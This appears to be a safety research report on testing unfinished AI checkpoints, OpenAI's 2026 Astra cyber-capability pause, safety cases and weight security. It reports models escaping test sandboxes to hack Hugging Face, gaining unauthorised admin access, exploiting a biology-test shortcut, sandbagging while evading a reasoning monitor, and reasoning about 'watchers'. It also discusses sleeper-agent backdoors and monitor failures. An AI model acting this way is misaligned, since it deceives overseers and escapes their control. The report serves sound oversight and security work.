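Apollo recommends concentrating on tendencies that a schemer would need, such as seeking power, pursuing long-term goals, and behaving well in training to protect some other goal. Ordinary faults are also worth tracking because they can help locate a bad dataset or a broken grader. Testers should record how often the model misbehaves separately from how often it writes about misbehaving or being tested, because one can rise while the other falls.

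| Misbehaviour | Related reasoning | Example | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | o3 under pressure to falsify records | A real improvement, or a tendency that no longer shows |
| Rises | Falls | Google's small training run | The reasoning has become less informative |
| Falls | Rises | Gemini 4 Argon compared with earlier models | The model may behave well because it suspects a test |
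| Rises | Rises | o3 with an incentive to score badly | The tendency is growing and still visible |

A fall in misbehaviour is hard to interpret when a model often recognises tests. Apollo found that Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. But 41 to 51% of Astra's samples mentioned that it might be in a test. Given this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that found the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, and the same doubt applies to that finding.

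A model may also recognise a test without saying so. On one set of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 was less likely than GPT-5.5 to mention that it was being tested. Apollo suggests in an appendix that GPT-5.6 may have recognised the tests so easily that it didn't need to mention them. A model's wording can also change during training. OpenAI found that o3 increasingly used terms such as "watchers" for oversight outside the task, and discovering this took extensive manual reading. Someone who searched every checkpoint's output for the same list of words would have missed part of the increase.

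A tendency may also weaken only under certain conditions. Apollo Research compared an early version of Claude Opus 4 with the one that Anthropic released. Scheming had fallen by half in tests where the prompt gave the model no goal, but had not changed significantly in tests where the prompt pushed it strongly towards a goal. A tester should therefore repeat the comparison in several settings, including some that the developer didn't use during training, before concluding that a tendency has gone.

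If a tendency changes sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints, the training data used between them is the best place to look for the cause. Apollo Research suggests starting with such short stretches, partly because a developer would have to reveal little to an outside reviewer. The cause may be one faulty dataset, which is fairly easy to remove, or a pressure spread across hundreds of tasks. Apollo's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help tell these cases apart.

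### Why repeated repairs can hide a fault

Developers usually fix the faults they notice. If a model starts cheating because a grader is easy to fool, they can fix the grader and restart from a checkpoint saved before the cheating began. Alternatively, they can continue from the current checkpoint and add examples of good behaviour to override the habit. The second repair is often quicker, but it leaves the model with whatever it learned from being rewarded for cheating.

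Either choice may be reasonable on its own. Apollo is concerned about a developer making many such repairs and keeping whichever ones make the warning sign disappear. This selects for models that don't show the sign, even if nobody rewards a model for hiding it.

Suppose each repair has a 5% chance of removing the cause and a 10% chance of removing only the sign. If the developer keeps trying until the sign is gone, the chance that it disappears within n repairs is 1 − 0.85ⁿ, or about 80% for ten repairs. However many repairs it takes, there is a two-thirds chance that the cause remains when the sign disappears.

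Written reasoning is especially vulnerable to this. Apollo argues that if developers repeatedly respond to alarming passages by training on examples with more pleasant reasoning, the effect becomes hard to distinguish from penalising the reasoning directly, as Google did by accident. A developer can reduce the danger by keeping some tests out of the repair process, so that it never chooses a repair merely because it improved those scores. The developer should also record what prompted each repair and what it changed. With that record, a reviewer can be more confident if a warning disappeared after the developer replaced a faulty grader than if it disappeared after the twelfth new dataset. Apollo acknowledges that nobody yet knows which kinds of repair are acceptable, or how many are too many.

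## Acting on a warning: OpenAI's Astra in 2026

Outsiders rarely learn how a developer responds to alarming test results from an unfinished model. The main exception is OpenAI's handling of Astra, which it released in September 2026 as GPT-6 Astra. Four weeks before the release, tests suggested that the model might have reached Critical, OpenAI's highest capability threshold for cybersecurity, and the company stopped part of its work on the model. But OpenAI was already slowing down for another reason, so the effect of the tests is not obvious.

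### Two reasons for slowing down

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment during tests of their hacking skills and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible.

Testing an unfinished model is therefore itself dangerous. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, a model in development may not have completed its safety training. Testers also tend to remove safeguards, because safeguards can hide what a model can do. After the incident, OpenAI found that running a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make it over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during such tests. So the conditions that best reveal an ability also remove much of the protection against it. Anthropic and Meta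 have also said that their models hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of tests and expert judgement. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold, and it released Astra two days later.

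OpenAI stopped several kinds of work that summer:

| Work that stopped | Main reason | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The incident | Case by case, some of it fairly soon |
| RL on the newest models meant for release, including some Astra training | The incident | After two weeks, at a smaller scale and under stricter controls |
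| Internal work on Astra that fell short of the new controls | The August 7 finding | As each piece of work met the controls; much was still paused on August 18 |
| The largest planned RL run, for future versions of Astra | Both | August 28 |
| Some smaller experimental runs | Not given separately | Still on hold on September 1 |

OpenAI's accounts differ slightly on the reason for the two-week halt. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on August 18, gives both the incident and the finding as reasons for the whole slowdown. The September post attributes the two-week halt to the incident alone. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also told reporters its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach.

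The clearest effect of the capability tests is the pause on Astra work that did not meet the controls. The tests also changed what OpenAI monitored. After the incident, the company required monitoring of all RL training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. After the August 7 finding, it extended this to every use of Astra with tools, including ordinary work by employees. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

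Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggests this could be the first time a leading developer has committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns. OpenAI could still continue any work that met the controls.

### What the Critical threshold requires

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that sets its capability thresholds, is concerned with severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

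1. It can find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human help.
2. It can devise a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Most of the published evidence concerns the first condition. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes laboratory tests in which the company's experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard tools. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra produced a working attack on a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy of the browser used in the test lacked some of the protections in the official release, and Astra adapted its attack to the official version in another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra developed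 an attack on the core of an operating system in less than 12 hours.

The benchmark results should be read with more caution. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspects that it had encountered some of those flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws during the test.

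Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. These results don't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's own, because OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents and let it work for more than a day, while Irregular's tests had no access to the public internet. Still, the condition requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI describes only two such successes in detail, so the conclusion involves some judgement.

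Evidence for the second condition is weaker. On a set of ten long attack tasks, Astra succeeded at least once on nine, compared with six for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its average success rate rose by 32 percentage points to 59%. These were contained tests, so they don't establish that Astra could complete a new kind of attack on a well-defended organisation. Meeting either condition is enough for the finding. OpenAI doesn't say which one it relied on, but its plain-language summary closely follows the first.

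### A measurement of a nearly finished model

The August 7 finding came from testing Astra itself. OpenAI did not describe extrapolating from earlier checkpoints or say how much training remained. Little probably remained, because OpenAI released Astra 27 days later and the large RL runs it held back were for future versions. The finding is therefore best understood as a provisional measurement of a nearly finished model.

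The warning came almost four weeks before Astra's release, but it gave no lead time on the ability itself, because Astra could probably already do what the testers feared. Four weeks may be enough to guard against misuse by the public, but not against theft of the weights or harm during development. An earlier case in biology was closer to a forecast, because OpenAI announced stronger safeguards in June 2025, while its models were still approaching the High threshold.

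At least one possible sign came earlier. Axios reports that on July 19, in a separate test, an internal model from the same family as Astra gained administrator access without permission. It used material that other agents had left behind, so the episode is weak evidence of the model's own skill, but it would still have been a good reason to begin a full assessment of the whole family. OpenAI has said that Astra itself was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

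OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a firm conclusion, about as long as outside guidance allows for a full assessment. It held back its largest run in the meantime, which partly prevented the model it was assessing from becoming outdated before the assessment ended.

### What OpenAI published about earlier versions

The system card mentions earlier versions of Astra only in passing. Some interim checkpoints used a shortcut in a biology test that involved picking out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. The test was supposed to hide how many candidates were correct, but these checkpoints inferred from a label in the test software that only one was. OpenAI discovered the shortcut by reading records of the model's work and retired the test partly because of it. A developer comparing only the scores of successive checkpoints could have mistaken the shortcut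 for a gain in biological skill.

The card also reports that Astra became better during training, especially during RL, at controlling its written reasoning, for instance by avoiding certain words on request. This had not happened with earlier OpenAI models, and OpenAI is investigating the cause. Astra also reasoned about graders and monitoring slightly more often as training progressed, though the increase varied between datasets.

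The card's discussion of cyber capability, the subject of the warning, compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol and not with its own earlier checkpoints. OpenAI's announcements don't give the scores behind the August 7 finding, the checkpoint that produced them, or the level at which the company would have issued a warning. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Astra's hacking ability grew steadily throughout RL or jumped shortly before August. If it grew steadily, tests in June or July might have given useful warning. Outsiders also can't tell whether the ability changed between August 7 and the release.

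OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing one graph of success on a fixed set of security tasks against the share of RL completed. It wouldn't have to reveal how much computation it had used or how any attack worked, and other developers could then judge how often they need to test. The case shows that a test during development can change a company's plans, but without such data it isn't evidence that anyone can forecast a dangerous cyber ability from earlier checkpoints.

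### What "cannot rule out" should trigger

A manager who receives a "cannot rule out" result could wait for better evidence or act as if the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI chose the second option for Astra's internal security, and the later assessment supported that decision. If the alarm had been false, the company would have lost some weeks of work on one model.

OpenAI applies the same principle to individual scores in its biology tests. Astra answered 63% of one set of laboratory questions correctly, below experts' 80%, but it refused to answer many of the others. When OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology partly because of such adjusted scores, but acknowledges that further laboratory studies could change that conclusion.

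OpenAI's response to the Astra finding suggests a procedure that other developers could follow:

1. Move the checkpoint and everything derived from it to systems secure enough for a model above the threshold, and stop any work that can't move. This includes evaluations, since the July incident began in one.
2. Hold any training run likely to make the model more capable.
3. Let safety work resume first, because the developer needs it to settle the question. OpenAI gave safety and alignment research priority in moving to its new secure systems.
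4. Set a date for the full assessment, and tell the government and outside testers. OpenAI informed the White House voluntarily.
5. Drop the extra controls only if the assessment gives strong reason to think the model is below the threshold.

The final step is hard because a model might deliberately do badly. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning detected fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. The same monitor detected nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to hide its abilities.

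A developer should therefore not withdraw a warning only because the model scores lower in a second round of tests. The developer should also be able to explain the first result, for example by showing that the model had cheated or had already seen the answers. Underperformance is less likely to distort high scores, because a model can't produce a working attack on a browser by performing below its ability.

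### Who can stop a run, and who can restart it

The July incident showed what can go wrong when it is unclear who must act. In late May, an internal team noticed agents breaking the rules. On June 27, according to Axios, a security tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. The agents broke into Hugging Face about two weeks later.

OpenAI has since changed its rules so that responders no longer need proof of danger before they act. Its monitoring system is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who then have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. An hour is short compared with the 29 hours that Astra's first browser attack took in the laboratory, but a faster model would reduce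 that margin.

A capability finding requires a slower decision by more senior people. For Astra's release, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The company says it is writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It would make sense to give these powers to different people. Any trained responder should be able to stop a run, because a mistaken stop usually wastes only hours or days of work. The people who approve a restart should not be responsible for the run's deadlines.

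Even so, everyone in this process works for OpenAI, which says it loses a great deal by delaying. Its competitors may not share that loss. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic says its guardrails already prevent the behaviour that might require such a pause. But Anthropic's own models had also broken into real systems during tests, so its position is a weak reason for other companies not to plan for a pause.

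### What should allow training to resume

Waiting won't remove a dangerous ability that a model already has, so the decision to resume training has to depend on the safeguards. Before restarting its largest run on August 28, OpenAI introduced new safety and security requirements for the training environment and used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. But OpenAI didn't say in its announcement what results would have kept the run on hold.

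A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for a more demanding standard, under which companies would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any RL run on a leading model. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, an organised argument, supported by evidence, about the risks of a particular activity. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of AI ability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

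A safety case has to state what it is trying to establish and address the evidence against it, so a list of passed tests is not enough. For an Astra training run, the main claim might be that the run won't cause severe harm through the model's own actions. The table shows how published results bear on three supporting claims. Some of the results come from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tested Astra.

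| Supporting claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Astra will stay within its task | It never attacked a forbidden target planted in one security test, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 55% of the time | In UK AISI's simulations, it attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out |
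| If it strays, isolation will contain it | OpenAI has separated risky work more strictly from the internet and from other systems | Astra defeated 10 of 22 software components modelled partly on OpenAI's own, though further barriers stand behind them |
| If isolation fails, monitors will catch it in time | A specialised monitor that saw both its actions and its reasoning caught nearly all the sabotage OpenAI told it to attempt | OpenAI's working monitor sometimes failed to give such sabotage the top priority that alerts the security team |

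None of the three safeguards is reliable alone, so the argument depends on their not all failing at once. If each failed in one run out of 100 and the failures were independent, all three would fail together in one run out of a million. But a model skilled enough to break out of isolation is probably also better at evading monitors. If a breakout made a monitoring failure ten times as likely, all three would fail together in one run out of 100,000. Nobody knows the real figures, so a safety case should include tests in which the model attacks several safeguards at once.

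The case also has to cover the model the run will produce, which may be much more capable than the one the developer tested. Since forecasts of how much RL will improve performance on long tasks are poor, approval should be temporary. A developer could permit training until RL compute had doubled, then test a new checkpoint and renew the case before going further. Approval should lapse sooner if the model gains a new tool, triggers a serious alert that responders can't explain, or becomes harder to monitor.

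OpenAI has accepted part of this last condition. The system card reports that Astra's reasoning reveals misbehaviour less often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. The company says it will not let monitoring deteriorate past a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. It has not said what that limit is, so neither its own testers nor outsiders can yet use it as a public criterion for stopping a run.

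## Guarding stored checkpoints

Pausing a training run, as OpenAI did with Astra, doesn't protect the checkpoints already produced. If someone steals one, the developer can't withdraw it or control how the thief uses it. A long run can leave hundreds of checkpoints, including many that nobody meant to release.

### What a thief gains from an unfinished model

Training a leading model is very expensive, but running one is cheap. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND argues that a thief who has the weights needs only two more things to misuse them: the computing power to run the model and its architecture, meaning how its parts fit together. RAND estimated that the computing power would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and a thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. RAND cites a training cost of $78 million for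 GPT-4. At half a cent per thousand tokens, the same money would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining is less useful to a thief than the finished model because it follows instructions badly and has not been annealed. But it has no refusals to remove, and a thief can fine-tune it just as a tester would. A checkpoint from the end of pretraining has most of the final model's knowledge but lacks the skills that RL adds. A checkpoint saved late in RL but before safety training may have nearly all of the final model's ability and few of its refusals.

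Safety testing can produce even more dangerous versions of a model, such as a "helpful-only" version or one trained for harmful tasks, as in OpenAI's gpt-oss test. A criminal who stole one wouldn't have to do the work of making it, so these versions need at least as much protection as the model the company plans to sell.

A thief who also takes the optimizer state can continue training from the point where the developer stopped. A thief with only the weights can still restart training with a fresh optimizer, though the loss usually rises temporarily. The optimizer state is therefore most useful to a rival with its own data centre, who would also need suitable data and code, while someone who only wants to misuse the model doesn't need the optimizer state.

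### How long it takes to copy one

A model with a trillion weights, at 2 bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. For each weight, the usual optimizer also stores a more precise copy and two running averages that guide how training adjusts it. These three numbers take up 4 bytes each, adding 12 terabytes. Llama 2's optimizer state was also about six times the size of its weights.

| What the thief copies | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 10 megabits per second |
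|---|---|---|---|
| Weights compressed to 4 bits each | 0.5 terabytes | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days |
| Weights at 2 bytes each | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |
| Weights and optimizer state | 14 terabytes | 31 hours | 130 days |

At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could copy the weights out overnight, before anyone came in to investigate an alert. A limit of 10 megabits per second would give the security team more than two weeks to notice. RAND expects the size of leading models to make theft easier to monitor or prevent, but that depends on the developer limiting and watching outgoing traffic. The limit has to apply to all traffic leaving the store combined, because a thief could otherwise split the file across many connections. It also wouldn't stop an employee from copying the weights to a portable drive.

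Compression weakens this protection. A thief who can run programs inside the store could reduce each weight to 4 bits before sending it, usually with only a modest loss of quality. The security team should therefore plan for the time in the first row of the table.

Stored checkpoints can be easier to isolate than released models. RAND points out that a commercial model usually has to be available online. An old checkpoint has no customers, so the developer can keep it on a system with no internet connection. Recent checkpoints are harder to isolate because the training software and the testers are still using them.

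### Whether more copies mean more risk

Suppose that each copy has a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others. The chance that a thief gets at least one of n copies is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

For 200 copies, this is about 18%, which seems to be a strong argument for deleting most of them.

Checkpoints in the same store don't have independent risks of theft, because someone who breaks in can probably take any of them. If the store has a 0.1% chance of a break-in, the risk is 0.1% whether it contains one checkpoint or 200. Spreading the checkpoints over ten similar, independent stores would raise the risk of at least one theft to about 1%. Extra checkpoints in one store still give a thief more to choose from, but the most capable one usually accounts for most of the danger.

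The number of people with access can matter more than either. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking the weights or losing a password that opens the store. The chance that at least one person does so in a year is about 5% with 50 people and 63% with 1,000. This calculation treats the chances as independent, which isn't fully true, since one stolen administrator account might open everything. Still, a developer would probably gain more by halving the number of people who can read the weights than by deleting half of the files.

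### Leaks and break-ins so far

RAND counted one known case by 2024, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites Meta's first Llama model, which appeared online in March 2023 after Meta shared it with researchers, and a model from the French company Mistral. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's early-access customers leaked a compressed copy of that model. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak and described the model as an old one that the company had distributed quite openly.

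In April 2026, members of a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release and had offered to about 40 organisations. They got in on the day it was announced. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices, which had leaked in a breach at Mercor, an AI training company. A security executive told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people had probably had legitimate access, which made a leak almost inevitable.

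SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that the contractor evaluated Anthropic's models, and that Bloomberg's source claimed the group could also reach other unreleased models. Anthropic told Euronews (2026) that it had no evidence that its own systems were affected or that the activity went beyond the contractor's environment. The reports describe people using the model, not copying its weights. This matters because Anthropic can cut off a user's access but could not take back stolen weights.

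The clearest public case involving unfinished models came in October 2026, when Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two break-ins. In the first, attackers used the company's own credentials. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that this breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" belonging to a limited set of accounts. Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026) reports that the second began at a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines.

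*Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes the exposed models as unfinished weights but doesn't identify which of the two breaches exposed them. By its account, the attackers mainly wanted resellable tokens that give access to AI models. Fireworks has not said how capable the exposed models were. Many may have been customised versions of open models, which would make the theft more a commercial loss than a public danger. But the case suggests that thieves can come across unfinished weights while looking for something else.

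In all of these cases, the model was exposed through a customer, a contractor, a supplier or a group of outside researchers. A developer therefore has to count its partners' systems among the places where its checkpoints could leak.

As of early December 2026, no leading developer appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of an unfinished model's weights. That is only weak reassurance because, as SecurityWeek notes, an advanced attacker can copy weights without altering the original file, so the owner may never find out.

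### What a series of checkpoints reveals about its data

A thief with two checkpoints can learn things about the training data that neither would reveal alone. Training on a passage raises the probability the model gives it, so if that probability jumps between two checkpoints, the passage was probably in the data used between them.

Suppose a model is given a person's name and has to produce their ten-digit phone number. An early checkpoint gives the right number a probability of one in ten billion, the same as guessing. The next checkpoint gives it one in a thousand. Someone with only the later checkpoint might never notice a number it produces so rarely, but someone with both would easily spot the ten-million-fold increase.

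In *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (2020), Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues compared language models from before and after an update and recovered detailed information about the text added in the update. In *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models* (2022), Jagielski and colleagues studied whether an attacker can tell if a particular record was in the training data. On four public datasets, attacks that used both the original and the updated model did significantly better than attacks on a single model. The risk was higher after an abrupt change in the data than after a gradual one.

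These models were far smaller than today's, and billions of tokens may separate neighbouring checkpoints in a large pretraining run, which makes any one document harder to detect. The danger is greater when a developer trains briefly on a small, distinctive dataset, such as customers' conversations. Worst-case safety tests also carry this danger, because a thief who had the checkpoints from before and after training on expert biology data might recover some of that material.

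A developer can reduce this risk by storing the two versions separately, under different keys, or by deleting the specially trained one. When deciding whether to publish or share a whole series of checkpoints, it also matters that a privacy check on the final model doesn't cover the earlier ones.

### Altered checkpoints

An attacker may want to alter a checkpoint rather than steal it. The developer might then continue training from the altered copy, and every later checkpoint, branch and finished model would descend from it. If the developer discovered only at the end of a run that someone had altered a checkpoint 30% of the way through, it might have to repeat the other 70% and all post-training.

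Later training may not remove the change. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but to insert flaws when the year was 2024. The hidden behaviour persisted through ordinary safety training. The team introduced it through training rather than by editing a stored file, but the result suggests that a developer can't count on later training to repair a corrupted checkpoint.

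Sites that host many models are obvious targets for attackers. After a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

The hash that identifies a checkpoint can also reveal an alteration. But if the hash sits beside the file, an attacker can replace both. A digital signature prevents this, because only someone with a secret key can produce it and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A sound procedure has four steps:

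1. When the training system saves a checkpoint, it calculates a hash of every file, including the optimizer state.
2. It adds the date, the training step and the hash of the checkpoint from which this one continued. A separate system that holds the secret key signs the whole record.
3. Before anyone loads the checkpoint, software recalculates the hashes and checks the signature.
4. If anything fails to match, the software refuses to load the files and alerts the security team.

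The date and step stop an attacker from swapping in an older checkpoint with a valid signature. The link to the previous checkpoint lets the developer find every model that descends from a corrupted one. Testers should run the same check before an evaluation, so they can show that their results apply to the weights they were asked to assess.

A signature shows only that the files haven't changed since the developer signed them. It can't detect poisoned training data or a change to the training program, either of which would produce a corrupted checkpoint with a valid signature. The file format also matters, because some older formats can contain code that runs as soon as someone loads the file, while newer ones store only the numbers.

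### How much protection a checkpoint needs

RAND's report is the usual starting point for protecting weights. The company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, summarises it in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which counts 38 distinct ways to attack weights and five levels of security. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 is for a developer that a state has made its top target.

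RAND interviewed 32 experts, and its 2024 estimates of which attackers could carry out which attacks are rough averages of expert opinion. A model as skilled at hacking as Astra might let a criminal group attempt attacks that the experts expected only from states, so a developer should be wary of assuming that level 3 still stops the attackers it was designed for.

Choosing a security level for an unfinished model is difficult because developers may not have tested it yet. RAND suggests that developers could apply protections by default to potentially risky models that they have not assessed. For a training run, this would mean setting the level before the first checkpoint, based on what the finished model might do, and lowering it only if tests justify that. Waiting for a warning sign would leave earlier checkpoints on less secure systems, and moving them afterwards doesn't help if someone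 has already stolen one.

OpenAI strengthened its protection of Astra's weights, including encryption, only after its August 7 finding, in time for the final weeks before release. It also promised to recommend security controls to the outside organisations that would run the riskiest tests. It has not said how it protected earlier checkpoints.

### Few places and narrow access

A later RAND report on algorithmic insights, the know-how behind AI progress, notes that a company can keep its weights in one place and secure them, whereas insights are spread across documents, code and people's heads. According to the FAR.AI talk, however, weights are sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though the speaker expects them increasingly to stay inside data centres.

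RAND observes that most uses of a model don't require reading the weights directly, so a developer can offer copy-resistant interfaces, which let employees use the weights without being able to download them. Testers may want to fine-tune a checkpoint or average it with its neighbours, as well as prompt it, but the secure system can carry out these operations itself. For example, a tester could submit a request to average four checkpoints and run a set of tests, then receive only the results.

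Outside testers could work in the same way. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes access that lets evaluators run any process on a model without copying its parameters. The interface must still limit how much it returns, because a tester who could read every internal value might gradually reconstruct the weights.

The same restrictions should apply to AI agents, since some have already broken out of test environments. An agent doing research on a training cluster should not have credentials to read or overwrite the checkpoint store, even if the employee who started it does.

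Encryption protects a checkpoint only if the thief doesn't also get the key. Most files in an archive can stay encrypted for months, with their keys stored on a different system and two people's approval required to use a key. A checkpoint in use is harder to protect, because the computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Some processors can keep data encrypted in memory and decrypt it only inside a protected area of the chip, which makes it much harder for someone who controls the machine to steal the weights.

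### Deleting copies and keeping evidence

The risk to a stored checkpoint adds up over time. A store with a 0.1% chance of a break-in each year has about a 1% chance over ten years. Deletion ends that risk for the copies it destroys, but it can also destroy evidence. Someone investigating an incident may need old checkpoints to find out when a behaviour began, and researchers may later invent new tests to run on them. A developer that wanted to hide a problem could also use the security risk as an excuse to delete them.

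An old checkpoint usually becomes less dangerous as other models catch up. In July 2026, UK AISI found that recent open models matched the hacking performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, a stolen checkpoint might give a hacker little extra help after a year or so. The gap may be longer in biology, especially if the makers of open models remove hazardous documents from their training data. RAND sees no value in securing copies of a model once it is public, but that doesn't apply to a private version its developer trained to be more dangerous.

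A sensible schedule would treat different kinds of copies differently. The table gives one possible version.

| Copy | When to delete it | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent saves for crash recovery | After the next round of tests, unless a result needs explaining | Hashes and test scores |
| Optimizer states | When the developer no longer expects to resume from that point | The weights, if useful for testing |
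| Weights selected for later investigation | After a fixed period, following a review | Hashes, test results and the reason for deletion |
| Versions trained to refuse less or cause harm | As soon as the assessment and any outside review are complete | The parent checkpoint, the method and the results |

Early deletion suits the specially trained versions in the last row because the developer can make them again at a small fraction of the cost of the original run. The hazardous data used to train them needs its own protection. A lost pretraining checkpoint is much harder to replace. Repeating the run would be expensive and would probably not produce exactly the same weights, because of small differences in how the hardware performs its calculations.

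The developer should set the deletion schedule before the run starts and suspend it after any serious incident or unexplained warning. Someone outside the training team should approve early deletions, since that team may have the most to lose from an investigation. For the copies it keeps longest, the developer could split the encryption key with an outside auditor, so that opening the archive, even a stolen copy, would require both parts. The developer could still delete the files, so the auditor would also need a way to check that they were there.

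Deleting a file doesn't remove forgotten backups. If each checkpoint has its own encryption key, the developer can destroy that key to make every encrypted copy unreadable, including stolen ones. This fails if someone has saved a decrypted copy elsewhere, which is another reason not to allow checkpoints on laptops. The signed hash is worth keeping after deletion because it contains none of the weights and can show whether a leaked file is an exact copy. It can't identify a compressed copy, like the one that leaked from Mistral, because compression changes the file. Mistral had also added a watermark, a hidden mark meant to identify the model. A developer that shares weights with partners could give each one a differently marked version.

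## Deciding whether to share checkpoints during training

Every outside group that can use a checkpoint adds a way for it to leak, so a developer needs a good reason to share one. Outsiders might evaluate the model, find weaknesses for the developer or others to repair, or forecast what the finished model will be able to do. These purposes call for different checkpoints and kinds of access. Developers have some experience of sharing checkpoints for evaluation and repair, but almost none for forecasting.

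### How long outside evaluators have had

Outside evaluators have often tested unfinished versions of models. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that rates AI companies' safety practices, that assessors received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the launch candidates. In an account of its external testing, OpenAI reports that it also gave assessors early checkpoints of GPT-5. But evaluators usually get these versions only days or weeks before release. The table gives examples from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

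| Model and release | Evaluator | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days with an earlier checkpoint |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | First checkpoint 28 days before release, three weeks of testing |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Early snapshot 7 days before release |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
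| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days with two checkpoints |

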